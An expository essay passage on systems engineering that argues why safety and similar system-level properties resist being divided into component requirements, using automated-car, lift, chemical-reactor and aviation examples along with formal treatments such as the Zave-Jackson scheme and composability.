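# System-level properties such as safety, and why they resist treatment as ordinary requirements

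## Requirements, architecture and system-level properties

Engineers who build a complex system, such as an airliner or a power station, usually write down what it must do, divide these requirements among its parts and check that each part meets its share. Critics within systems engineering have long argued that this procedure does not work for safety, security and some related properties, because no single part has these properties and they depend on how the parts interact with each other and with the outside world. They conclude that engineers have to design such properties into the system's architecture from the start.

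Neill, Sangwan and Paulish (2009), in *An Architecture-Centric Approach for Systems Design*, call properties of the whole system "systemic" and properties of individual components "systematic". They argue that systemic properties are hard to add once designers have divided a system up by function.

Engineers agree that a whole system has something its parts lack. *Systems Architecture* (Booch, 2010) quotes the definition used by the field's professional body, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), which describes a system as a collection of elements that together produce results the elements could not produce alone, mainly because of how they connect. The architecture of a system is then its parts, their relations to one another and the boundary between the system and its environment. Engineers disagree about what this means for how they should write and check requirements.

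### An ordinary requirement, from statement to test

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do or be. In the glossary of its systems engineering handbook, NASA distinguishes requirements from the expectations that come before them. A customer's wish remains an expectation until engineers restate it as a "shall" statement.

Car buyers expect a car to brake promptly. Engineers might turn this into a system requirement, here with invented figures: the car shall reach full braking force within 300 milliseconds of a braking command. Braking depends on several components, so the engineers allocate the requirement, assigning a part of it to each. The car's data network gets 20 milliseconds to deliver the command. The brake controller, a small computer that sets the pressure at each wheel, gets 50, and the hydraulics get the remaining 230.

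The controller's developers divide their share further, into 10 milliseconds to read and check the command, 25 to compute the pressures and 15 to drive the valves. Design choices also create new requirements, which NASA calls derived requirements. For example, if braking commands travel over the same network as the music system, someone has to require that braking messages go first, even though no buyer asked for that.

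Engineers link each requirement to its parent above and its children below, a practice called traceability. If the hydraulics supplier reports that it can achieve 250 milliseconds at best, not the required 230, an engineer can follow the link upwards and see that another component must respond 20 milliseconds faster. Testing comes last, when technicians send the controller thousands of commands on a bench and record the slowest response, then later repeat the measurement on the assembled car. The same requirement therefore guides the design at the start and is used to decide whether to accept the product at the end. SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, includes both among the roles of system requirements.

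The procedure assumes that if every component meets its requirements, and the builders connect the components as designed, the system will meet its own requirements. This holds for braking time because the delays occur one after another, so 20, 50 and 230 milliseconds add up to 300. But each figure has to be the worst case in the finished car. A network that delivers a message in 20 milliseconds on a test bench with little traffic may take longer when every other device is sending.

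Commercial aviation has succeeded with similar reasoning. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes how aircraft engineers trace each hazard to components and give every component a reliability target, chosen so that the whole aircraft meets the US regulator's required failure rate. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a leading advocate of the critique, credits this success partly to designs that change slowly, so that lessons from past accidents still apply. She reports that accident rates rose and pilots began to make different kinds of error where manufacturers introduced computer-controlled flight and electronic cockpit displays.

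### A car that must not hit pedestrians

An automated car might have four main components: a camera, a detector that finds pedestrians in the camera's images, a planner that chooses speed and path, and brakes. The detector is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on example images, not from rules that a programmer wrote. If the engineers write a system requirement that the car shall not hit pedestrians, they must decide which component to allocate it to.

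A car's safety is hard to assign to any one component, even the object detector, which is the obvious candidate. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) names two ways in which a detector can contribute to a collision. It can miss an object, or it can recognise the object but mark its position wrongly. Yet missing a pedestrian on the far pavement causes no harm, and a miss in one image may not matter if the detector corrects it in the next while the car still has room to stop. Even a perfect detector does not stop the car, and the planner can choose correctly based on a list of pedestrians that is wrong. Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that when a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, we do not say that the brakes failed.

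Suppose, again with invented figures, that the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second. The detector needs 0.5 seconds to confirm a pedestrian, the planner 0.1 to react and the brakes 0.3 to reach full force, so the car travels 12.5 metres before it slows. It then needs a further *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration, assumed constant. On a dry road, with *a* at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 12 metres, for a total of about 25. On a wet road with half the grip, the total is about 37. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car stops in time on the dry road but hits the pedestrian on the wet one, even though every component has performed as before.

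The planner should drive more slowly in the rain, but the right speed depends on the detector's delay, the response of the brakes, the grip of the road and the distance at which people tend to appear. If an update makes the detector more accurate but 0.3 seconds slower, the car travels another four metres before it starts braking, and the team responsible for the planner may never hear of the change. The safety requirement applies to the car on its street, and engineers can specify exactly what one component must do to meet it only after they have specified the other components and the driving conditions.

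### Terms for properties of the whole

Engineers commonly divide requirements into functional ones, which state what the system does (the car shall keep to its lane), and non-functional ones, which state how it must be or how well it must perform. They call the non-functional properties "ilities" because many have names with that ending, such as reliability, maintainability and changeability, though the group also includes security and safety. Safety is distinctive because it depends on interaction, which the functional/non-functional split does not capture. A limit on braking time, for example, is also normally a non-functional requirement, but it can be divided among components without trouble.

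Safety engineering starts from losses. The handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis), in a passage reproduced by the Eclipse Foundation, defines a loss as involving something of value to stakeholders. Losses usually mean death or injury, but they also include pollution and leaks of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the automated car, one hazard is that it is moving towards a pedestrian and can no longer stop before reaching them. The pedestrian may still jump clear, but the designers cannot control that, so they try to prevent the hazard itself.

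A safety constraint is a limit on the behaviour of the system or a component that must hold to prevent a hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates for wording these constraints. A high-level constraint takes the form "Controller X shall not allow A", while a more detailed one requires a controller to give a certain command within a set number of seconds of a certain event. The second template has the same grammar as the 50-millisecond requirement on the brake controller, but its number comes from an analysis of how people could get hurt, whereas the 50 milliseconds came from dividing up the car's braking time.

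In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson distinguishes requirements from constraints more sharply. Requirements derive from the system's mission, and constraints limit the acceptable ways of achieving it. For example, a chemical plant exists to make chemicals, under the constraint that it must not poison the neighbours. Constraints can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency, and a door that obeys only one of these rules is dangerous.

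An assurance level sets how rigorously developers must build and check a function or component. Civil aviation uses the letters A to E, with A for the most critical functions. Fenn and colleagues explain that the level addresses systematic errors, which are mistakes people make in specifying and building, and that a separate limit covers how often the function may fail per hour of operation. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic, in which an autonomous system is designed to operate. The car in the example might have a domain of city streets in dry weather. The specification would then exclude the wet-road collision, but some component would have to detect when it starts to rain.

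### Safety and reliability

*Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. NASA similarly defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Fenn and colleagues report that aviation practitioners use a more modest definition, the state in which risk is acceptable. The difference matters in practice because a regulator can put a number on acceptable risk but hardly on freedom from danger.

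A reliable system can be unsafe. Leveson recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere, even though no component had failed.

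Leveson's remedy, to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, would make an ordinary requirement, so a defender of ordinary requirements can fairly say that the programmers were simply given a bad one. But nobody would have found the remedy by improving the computer, the valves or the gearbox one at a time, because someone had to think about the catalyst, the water and the alarm together.

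A safe system can also be unreliable. A nuclear power station that shuts itself down at every false alarm, several times a month, is a poor source of electricity, but the shutdowns do not endanger people nearby. Whether shutting down is safe depends on the system's surroundings. An aircraft cannot always switch its systems off in flight, and an automated car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle to other traffic.

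Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. The two properties also overlap a good deal. INCOSE slides from 2018 sort scenarios into unreliable but not unsafe, unsafe but not unreliable, and both. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which Booch traces to the failure of its O-ring seals, is in the last group, and better seals would have helped. He contrasts it with the Mohave power station in Nevada, where in 1971 a damaging resonance developed between electrical and mechanical parts that otherwise worked properly. The critique is compatible with component failures being important. It requires only that eliminating them would not prevent accidents like the one at Mohave.

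### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that engineers have built a system to its specification. Validation establishes that the specification was the right one or, in NASA's terms, that the product fulfils its intended use in its intended environment. SEBoK's *System Validation* summarises verification as "done right" and validation as "does right", but divides them slightly differently. It compares the product with the design in verification, and with both the system requirements and the stakeholders' needs in validation.

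The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can fail even when its components work as specified. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software engineers, however, had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so they wrote software that shut down the engines on receiving them. According to the INCOSE slides, the shutdown happened while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface. Verifying the legs or the software alone would not have revealed the problem, because both matched their specifications. The software specification wrongly assumed that the legs would produce these signals only on landing.

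The automated car's detector raises the same problem less visibly. Suppose its developers must show that it finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a fixed set of test images. They can verify that in an afternoon, but they cannot use images to validate 99 per cent as the right figure for a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. One criterion for an acceptable requirement in NASA's glossary is that engineers can validate it "at the level of the system structure at which it is stated". An engineer can justify the brake controller's 50 milliseconds by adding up three numbers, but justifying the detector's 99 per cent requires knowing how the planner reacts to a miss, how long the miss lasts, how well the car brakes and who is likely to be crossing the road.

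## The critique of architecture that starts from functions

Nobody can justify a figure for the pedestrian detector until someone has chosen the car's other components and decided how they connect. In most projects, the people making those choices start from the system's functions. They list what the system has to do, split each function into smaller ones until a single component can perform each, and connect the components. Specialists in reliability, security and the other ilities then examine the structure and strengthen it where they can. Neill and colleagues object that by then the structure determines much of what the specialists are trying to improve.

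### From functions to parts

*The Influence of Architecture in Engineering Systems* (Crawley, de Weck and colleagues, 2004) describes the sequence in more detail. Engineers draw up a functional architecture, a partly ordered list of the activities the system must perform. At the same time, they break its physical form into subsystems that can perform those activities, stopping when they reach single parts or items they already have. For the automated car, "drive without a driver" is divided into "see the road", "choose a path" and "follow the path". A camera and detector perform the first, a planner performs the second, and the brakes and steering perform the third.

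Engineers have good reasons to start from functions. Customers ask for functions and notice at once when one is missing, whereas the benefits of an ility mostly appear over the life of the system. Separate functions also let teams build in parallel. De Weck, Ross and Rhodes (2012), in *Investigating Relationships and Semantic Sets amongst System Lifecycle Properties (Ilities)*, add that ilities have traditionally received less attention than properties that are easier to test in a laboratory or in the field. Researchers have hardly neglected safety, though. When de Weck and colleagues counted how often twenty ilities appeared in the titles and abstracts of engineering papers from 1884 to 2010, safety came third, behind quality and reliability. The critics object to when in a project engineers deal with safety.

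According to Crawley and colleagues, the assumption that sound parts, correctly joined, make a working system holds best for modular systems, whose parts are relatively independent. Many systems cannot be fully modular, because separate parts add weight or waste energy. Interactions between their parts then cause trouble when engineers assemble the system, near the end of development. A serious problem at that stage can force the designers to reopen a series of earlier decisions, perhaps after they have spent the budget for making those decisions.

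An early choice of jet engine limits later design choices. A high-bypass engine gets its thrust from a large fan, so it is wide and suits the space under an airliner's wing. A low-bypass engine is long and thin and fits inside a fighter's fuselage. A fighter designer who switched to a high-bypass engine late in the project would have to redesign the aircraft around it.

Electricity grids are a closer parallel to the safety problem. Connections between regions let one with spare power help another that is short. But when a shortage in one region is severe enough to bring down its grid, the failure can spread along the same connections and black out regions that had no fault. A list of the grid's functions would include sharing power but would not reveal this danger.

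The critics describe ordinary practice as somewhat more orderly than it is. Crawley and colleagues note that architects move back and forth between the upper and lower levels of a design as they learn what their decisions imply. Fenn and colleagues likewise call top-down working a common assumption that often fails in practice. Their own work on fitting machine learning into aircraft starts from a technology that has already been chosen. Engineers who revisit their early choices can correct some of them, though corrections become more expensive as the project goes on.

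### One camera or two sensors

Suppose the designers of the automated car add an emergency check, a second function that looks for obstacles and brakes hard if the planner has not reacted. The functional requirements are now to detect pedestrians, plan a path that avoids them, and brake if something blocks the path. These requirements don't specify sensors, so the designers can feed the emergency check from the existing camera or give it its own radar.

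Suppose, again with invented figures, that the main detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the emergency check misses 1 in 100, whichever sensor the check uses. If the two have separate sensors and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100).

Now suppose the two functions share the camera, and low sun blinds it in 1 encounter out of 2,000. Each function's own miss rate stays the same, because it already includes these encounters. But both functions now miss the pedestrian whenever the sun blinds the camera, which happens 50 times in 100,000 encounters. Unrelated failures add less than one more such miss. The car is therefore about fifty times more likely to overlook a pedestrian completely, although it has the same functions and each performs as well on its own as before.

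Fenn and colleagues cite a counter-argument to separate sensors by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system to have better perception than any monitor with its own sensors. They would therefore let the monitor use the main system's inputs. In the car example, separate sensors remain better even if the radar is considerably less reliable than assumed. If the radar-based check misses 1 pedestrian in 20 instead of 1 in 100, both functions miss 5 in 100,000, still a tenth of the figure for the shared camera. The radar would have to miss about half of all pedestrians before sharing became the better choice. This calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated, and mud on the front of the car or a fault in a common power supply could disable both sensors at once.

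If the designers discover the problem late, they will already have settled the shape of the bumper, the wiring and the load on the computer, and a radar needs room in all three. They are more likely to write software that slows the car when the image is too bright than to add a radar. That would make the car safer but leave it with only one view of the road. Critics have this kind of fix in mind when they say that engineers can only patch a property they left until later.

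### Putting the properties first

Neill and colleagues propose reversing the order. They demonstrate their method on GenHealth, a planned system for monitoring gas-turbine generators on ships, where equipment can fail as often as every 600 hours.

The method starts with a quality attribute workshop, where stakeholders agree on the system's main goals and turn each into a quality attribute scenario, a short description of a clear stimulus and response. For example, the goal of availability becomes a scenario in which sensor data begin to show a malfunction, and GenHealth must predict the fault and notify engineers on board and ashore within 30 minutes. The limit is 30 minutes because most serious faults would stop or damage a generator in about that time. The participants then rank the scenarios.

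In the next stage, attribute-driven design, the architect draws the whole system as one box and splits it to satisfy the scenarios in order of priority. Security comes first in GenHealth, so the architect adds a component that checks who users are and what they may do, and another that encrypts data sent over exposed links. For availability, the architect adds a standby data logger and a component that switches to it if regular signals from the first logger stop. Statistical studies for future generator designs come last, and because they need heavy computation, they get their own database and computing resources. An architect who had split the system by function might well have put these studies in the same component as fault prediction, where they could delay a warning.

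The case study is simplified and ends with a first-pass architecture on paper. Neill and colleagues did not build the system or have another team start from functions so that they could compare the results. They show that engineers can follow the method, but not that it produces better systems. Much of their argument also concerns how long a system stays useful, because a structure that adapts easily can survive changes in what its users want. They do not include safety among the properties they rank for GenHealth, although it is perhaps the property for which a late patch would matter most.

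Where architects already have several candidate structures, they can compare them with a procedure such as the Architecture Trade-off Analysis Method. As Fenn and colleagues describe this family of methods, engineers first define what drives the choice and write prioritised scenarios. They list the options, weight the attributes that matter, and analyse every option against every attribute in each scenario. For the car, the scenarios might be low sun, heavy rain and a metal drain cover that looks like an obstacle on radar. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

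| Attribute | Emergency check shares the camera | Emergency check has its own radar |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians that both functions miss, per 100,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Extra cost per car | none | €100 |
| Needless emergency stops, per 100,000 km | 1 | 3 |
| Main evidence to gather | how often the camera fails | whether camera and radar fail together |

The radar prevents more collisions with pedestrians, but it also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, and a car behind may then run into it. Comparing only missed pedestrians would hide that risk. The last row reflects a point about aviation from Fenn and colleagues, who say architects should also consider how easily they can produce evidence that a design meets its safety requirements, since a design that nobody can get approved is of little use.

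None of this derives the architecture from the safety goal. Fenn and colleagues say that architects propose a structure from experience, then test whether it has the properties they want. Architects can use the method to rank the radar above the shared camera only after somebody has thought of the radar.

### A weak and a strong version

The critique makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that engineers cannot allocate safety to components the way they allocate a function or a share of the braking time. For example, the shared camera is dangerous because two functions depend on it, and engineers would miss that danger if they only set a separate safety target for each function.

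The strong version of the critique is that engineers should treat safety as an aim that shapes the whole architecture, not as a requirement. This view has some merit. A team that has ticked off a requirement tends to stop thinking about it. A specification written at the start of a project also covers only the dangers known then, and later design decisions create new ones, as the emergency check created the danger of braking unnecessarily.

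Yet the critics mostly defend only the weak version. Neill and colleagues' method produces requirements written as "shall" sentences, one of which sets a 30-minute limit. Fenn and colleagues treat safety as an abstract architectural property that engineers must interpret for each architecture, but still expect a finished architecture to have all its requirements allocated, including those for safety. Leveson's distinction between requirements and constraints is closer to the strong version, but engineers write her constraints as checkable "shall not" sentences too.

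*A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) takes the same middle course, allocating requirements to functions only after considering the behaviour of the whole car. The paper argues that engineers cannot establish a vehicle's safety from one view of it, such as its software structure or its wiring. In its example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour while a parked van hides two people waiting to cross. The paper identifies dangerous behaviours, such as approaching too fast, and sets the goal that the car shall approach the crossing at an adequate speed. "Adequate" is deliberately vague, because no single speed suits every variation of the scene. The car has to work out the speed while driving, and the engineers trace what that decision depends on and assign the resulting requirements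 to functions.

### The case for ordinary requirements

Opponents of the strong version argue that most "non-functional" requirements are ordinary requirements with a misleading name. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) examines 11 industrial specifications from five companies, for products that included business software and railway equipment. The companies had labelled 346 of the 1,841 requirements as non-functional or as concerning some quality. The researchers excluded 56 that were out of scope or that they could not understand, and split up those that combined several requirements, which produced 530 single requirements.

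They found that 74.7 per cent of the 530 requirements described how the system behaves. The other 25.3 per cent concerned how engineers represent or implement the system, for example which operating system it must run on. Engineers could have written system tests for 51.5 per cent, because these described behaviour visible from outside. More than a fifth were plain functions listed under the wrong heading.

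Eckhardt and colleagues left out requirements they could not understand, which removed some of those that would be hardest to test. Even if all 56 excluded requirements had counted as non-behavioural, behavioural requirements would still make up about two thirds of the total. The classification is a more serious weakness. In a pilot study, independent raters agreed so poorly that the researchers revised their scheme, and two of the researchers then classified the requirements together, without an independent check.

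The study also has no separate category for safety, because it uses only a software quality standard's model of internal and external quality, which lacks one. Safety appears only in passing, as in a railway specification that limits how often equipment may have a "wrong side failure" (a failure towards danger).

Still, the results count against the strong version, at least for software and related fields. If engineers can write a test for a property, they have little reason to keep it out of the specification. The results don't rule out the weak version, because a requirement that can be tested on the whole system may still be hard to divide among its parts. Only 85 of the 530 requirements explicitly concerned architecture, but Eckhardt and colleagues point out that others can affect it just as much. For example, a requirement for 99.999 per cent availability describes behaviour that users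 can see, but an architect may have to duplicate half the system to meet it.

Keeping quality requirements apart from functional ones also has drawbacks. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández surveyed 103 practitioners for *On the distinction of functional and quality requirements in practice* and found that they develop the two kinds very differently, for instance in testing. In their earlier study, the same researchers recalled industrial projects that had documented the two separately and whose products later failed an outside company's acceptance tests.

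A more direct challenge to the weak version is that engineers can turn an ility into a component requirement by passing it down to subsystems. The people in charge of a whole aircraft often know too little about a fuel tank to write detailed requirements for it, but they can pass safety down as a general aim and let the tank's specialists turn it into figures. The specialists might require that the probability of a tank explosion caused by lightning stay below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and then redesign the fasteners and gaskets.

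The example works because the danger lies largely within one subsystem, and an exploding tank is a disaster whatever the rest of the aircraft is doing. The safety of emergency lighting depends more on the rest of the aircraft. If one or two of the twelve floor-level lights around a galley fail, the aircraft may still be able to leave, provided they are at the back, where passengers walking to the exit need them least. The lighting specialists cannot decide this from the lights alone, because they also need to know where people will walk. The weak version therefore needs a qualification. Engineers can allocate the parts of safety that one subsystem controls, and the size of that share varies by hazard.

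The most practical argument against the strong version comes from contracts and regulation. A buyer cannot refuse delivery because the designers thought too little about safety, and a regulator needs something to inspect. In aviation, US and European regulators have published eleven principles of fail-safe design, including backup systems, warnings and tolerance of errors, and advise that a design usually needs to combine at least two of them. Assurance levels also require evidence that the system was developed carefully. Much of what regulators inspect is therefore the architecture and the process used to develop it.

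The car's designers could use the same approach and require that the emergency check not depend on the main camera. An inspector can confirm this from a wiring diagram, and the requirement would have ruled out the dangerous design. Such a requirement is a serious objection to the strong version. But somebody had to compare the two designs to know the requirement was worth writing. It also applies to the relation between components, so neither the camera team nor the radar team can satisfy it alone.

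Putting a number in a requirement does not always make it checkable. Slides from a 2015 INCOSE talk give the example "The system shall have a Mean Time Between Failures of 10,000 hours", which does not define a failure. A communication system might run for 10,000 hours without stopping and still lose several messages an hour. What counts as a failure may also differ between a home base and a conflict zone.

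The names of the ilities are no clearer. De Weck and colleagues gave twelve people with experience in the field definitions of fifteen ilities and asked them, in four groups, to work out which ilities served as means to which others. The groups proposed 80 links, of which 44 came from only one group and 13 from three or four. The exercise was small and left out safety, but the participants disagreed even though they had the same definitions. De Weck and colleagues respond by trying to define the terms more precisely so that engineers can write verifiable requirements for properties such as robustness and survivability, an aim that conflicts with the strong version.

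*From Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), an article in the Dutch engineering magazine Mikroniek, offers a way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice by sorting the ways engineers already protect a non-functional property into functionalisation, budgeting and system-level validation. In the automated car, the emergency check turns part of safety into a function, the 300 milliseconds of braking time are a budget, and driving the whole car into low sun would be validation. The weak version of the critique restricts only budgeting, and only for safety and properties like it.

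### Budgets for mass and cost

Paul Collopy, an aerospace engineer who helped develop value-driven design, argues that fixed budgets are wasteful even for properties that engineers can add up, such as mass and cost. Suppose the wing team and the engine team on an aircraft each have a mass limit, and each has just met it. Removing one more kilogram would cost the wing team $1,000, while the engine team spent $10,000 removing its last one. If the wing became a kilogram lighter and the engine a kilogram heavier, the aircraft would weigh the same and cost $9,000 less. Neither team has a reason to propose this, because both have met their requirements.

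Value-driven design replaces the limits with prices. Engineers build a model that converts the attributes of the whole aircraft into a single value, such as lifetime profit, and use it to calculate what saving a kilogram is worth in each component. If saving a kilogram is worth 4,000 dollars, the wing team keeps removing mass until the next kilogram would cost more than that to remove, and the engine team stops spending 10,000 dollars to save one.

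The weak version of the critique does not apply to this case, since mass can be divided among components without error. Collopy's objection resembles the strong version in rejecting requirements as a way of handling a property. But his objection applies to almost any property that engineers divide into fixed budgets, so it is not specific to safety.

His remedy is also hard to apply to safety. The number of injuries that a slower detector causes depends on how fast the planner drives, so a price on delay that suits one planner may be wrong for another. Someone must also put a money value on an injury. A regulator will not accept a more dangerous aircraft in exchange for lower running costs, so engineers still need a fixed limit on risk alongside the prices.

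## Why a safety goal does not divide into component requirements

The weak version of the critique is a logical question about when requirements on the components guarantee a goal for the whole system. Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, answered it in the 1990s. Their answer shows how a system can miss a safety goal even when every component is correct.

### Assumptions about the world

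In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world that a new machine is supposed to affect. A specification contains only what programmers need to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. The brake controller's 50 milliseconds would be a specification in this sense.

A machine can sense and control things only at its own boundary, so a specification alone rarely guarantees a condition out in the world. Engineers also need assumptions about how the world behaves. Zave and Jackson published the full scheme in 1997, and it can be written as

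K, S ⊢ R

where K stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. For the automated car, R might be that the car stops before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. S covers the car's speed and the delays of the detector, planner and brakes, and K includes the grip of a dry road. In the earlier collision on the wet road, K was false although every component satisfied S.

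False assumptions are often hard to spot. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, but it can detect engine speed, so the designers specify that it must release the brake when engine speed rises. They assume that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press the accelerator only when they want to set off. If both assumptions hold, the brake releases only when the driver wants it to. But on a hot day the air conditioner can switch on and raise the engine speed, which releases the handbrake while the car is standing still.

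The designers could make the controller ignore rises caused by the air conditioner, or have the driver press a button to release the brake. Either remedy is an ordinary requirement, like the one for the chemical reactor. But a team that studies only braking has no obvious reason to think of the air conditioner.

Van Lamsweerde also repeats Jackson's explanation of an accident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The designers of its braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption fails during aquaplaning, when the plane slides on a film of water and its wheels don't turn.

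Laws of nature always hold, but an assumption such as "nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C" may not, and a machine cannot make people behave as its designers expect. To test a doubtful assumption, van Lamsweerde recommends that engineers negate it and search for circumstances that would make the negation true. In the handbrake example, this search leads to the air conditioner. The method works only for assumptions that someone has noticed making.

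When several teams share the work, they need more assumptions, because each team has to treat the other components as part of the world. The planner's developers, for example, assume that the detector takes 0.5 seconds. Each team can show that its own component meets S, but somebody responsible for the whole car has to check K.

### Composable and emergent properties

Some properties of a whole are much easier to divide than others. Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, gives a formal test. A property *p* is composable if there is a function *f* such that

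*p*(comp(C₁, …, Cₙ)) = *f*(*p*(C₁), …, *p*(Cₙ))

Here comp is a way of joining the components C₁ to Cₙ into a system. The function *f* may use only each component's value for the same property. If no such function exists, the property is emergent. Mass is composable because *f* adds up the masses of the components.

Reich's example of an emergent property is the resonance frequency of a circuit made of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. This is the frequency at which the circuit responds most strongly. None of the three components has a resonance frequency, so *f* has no inputs. But an engineer can easily calculate it from other properties of the components, as 1/(2π√(*LC*)), where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance.

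A circuit with a 1 millihenry inductor and a 1 microfarad capacitor resonates at about 5,000 hertz, and so does one with 4 millihenries and a quarter of a microfarad. If a buyer combines the second design's inductor with the first design's capacitor, the circuit resonates at about 2,500 hertz, although each part was right in its own design. Engineers can write a requirement for each part only after choosing the two values together, and those requirements will specify inductance and capacitance, not frequency.

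Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, points out in *Composition of Critical Properties* that a single component can easily make an aircraft unsafe, but none can make it safe by itself. He says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves other components only as part of one of these.

The car's rate of overlooked pedestrians fails Reich's test even though engineers can measure a miss rate for each function. The earlier rates were 1 in 1,000 for the main detector and 1 in 100 for the emergency check. If the two never miss the same person, the car overlooks nobody. If the emergency check misses everyone the detector misses, the car overlooks 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The same two rates allow both outcomes, so engineers cannot calculate the car's rate from them alone.

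The engineers could calculate the answer if they also recorded which pedestrians each function misses. Whether a property is composable therefore depends on what they record about each component. Reich adds a complication for security, which engineers can define only in relation to an attacker with particular abilities.

### Dividing part of a safety goal

Engineers may be able to divide part of a safety goal even when they cannot divide all of it. In *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*, Black and Koopman (2008) proposed a method in which engineers first identify which components affect a safety goal, whether directly or indirectly. In the automated car, the brakes act on the speed directly, while the planner, detector and camera affect it through the brakes. The engineers then use a "goal coverage strategy" to write subgoals along these control paths. Black and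 Koopman applied the method to a lift with distributed controls and to a semi-autonomous car.

A hypothetical lift can violate its safety goal even when each of its components meets its subgoal. The safety goal is that the doors are never open while the lift is moving. One computer controls the doors, another controls the motor, and each reports its state to the other over a network. The door computer may open the doors only if the latest report shows that the lift is standing still, and the motor computer may start the lift only if the latest report shows that the doors are closed. Reports take a tenth of a second to arrive. If both computers act within the same tenth of a second, each meets its subgoal, but the lift starts moving while its doors are opening.

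The designers could require each computer to hold a permission before acting, and let only one computer hold it at a time. This rule governs the relation between the two computers. They could instead fit a lock that keeps the doors shut unless the lift is stationary, and cuts the motor's power while the doors are open. The lock would enforce almost the whole goal by itself. So a safety goal that is hard to divide in one architecture can be easy to allocate in another.

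Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, defined emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identified special cases in which engineers can partly divide an emergent safety goal. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, describes their approach as a search for local goals that together are equivalent to the system's goal, with an unknown remainder, X, where necessary. In symbols, with ∧ for "and":

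G ⇔ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ X

The engineers try to make X as small as possible. Even if they never find out what X contains, the local goals are useful as warnings, because G fails whenever any of them fails. But meeting every local goal does not guarantee G, which can still fail because of X. In the lift example, X would include the rule about the permission.

Black and Koopman then tested their subgoals on an implementation of a semi-autonomous car. They used the path analysis to set safety goals for key subsystems, and monitored both these goals and the system's own goals while it ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system's goals but missed others, so the subgoals together did not fully cover the system's goals. Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that system testers might have missed.

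These results suggest that a safety goal can be partly divided into subgoals, but they do not show why the subsystem monitors missed some violations. Perhaps no set of subgoals could have covered the goal, or a better set would have. Rushby suspects that the method relies on too simple a view of how local goals combine when components interact.

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, describe contracts as a practical way to include assumptions about a system's environment in its specification. In the lift, a contract for the door computer would have to state how old a report may be, which would draw attention to the tenth of a second. Even with such contracts, the components still need to be examined together. Gleirscher and Kugele, who surveyed about two decades of work on safety design, also found a lack of research on dividing system safety into separate local concerns.

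### Properties that an implementation can lose

Engineers also move from a goal to a product by refinement, replacing a specification that leaves choices open with a more definite design. The usual rule is that the finished system may do only what the specification allows. If every run the specification allows keeps the car below 50 kilometres an hour, every run of the finished car will too.

Refinement does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose a device stores a secret, either 0 or 1, and its specification allows it to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If the device can produce either output with either secret, an observer who sees the output cannot be certain what the secret is. Suppose a programmer then writes software that always outputs the secret. The software obeys the specification, because every output is still 0 or 1, but an observer can now learn the secret from the output.

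Engineers see the difference when they compare complete sets of runs. Each run can be written as a pair, (secret, output). The specification allows (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The leaking software produces only (0,0) and (1,1), while software that always outputs 0 produces (0,0) and (1,0) and leaks nothing. Both programs can produce (0,0), so an inspector who sees only that run cannot tell whether the program that produced it is secure.

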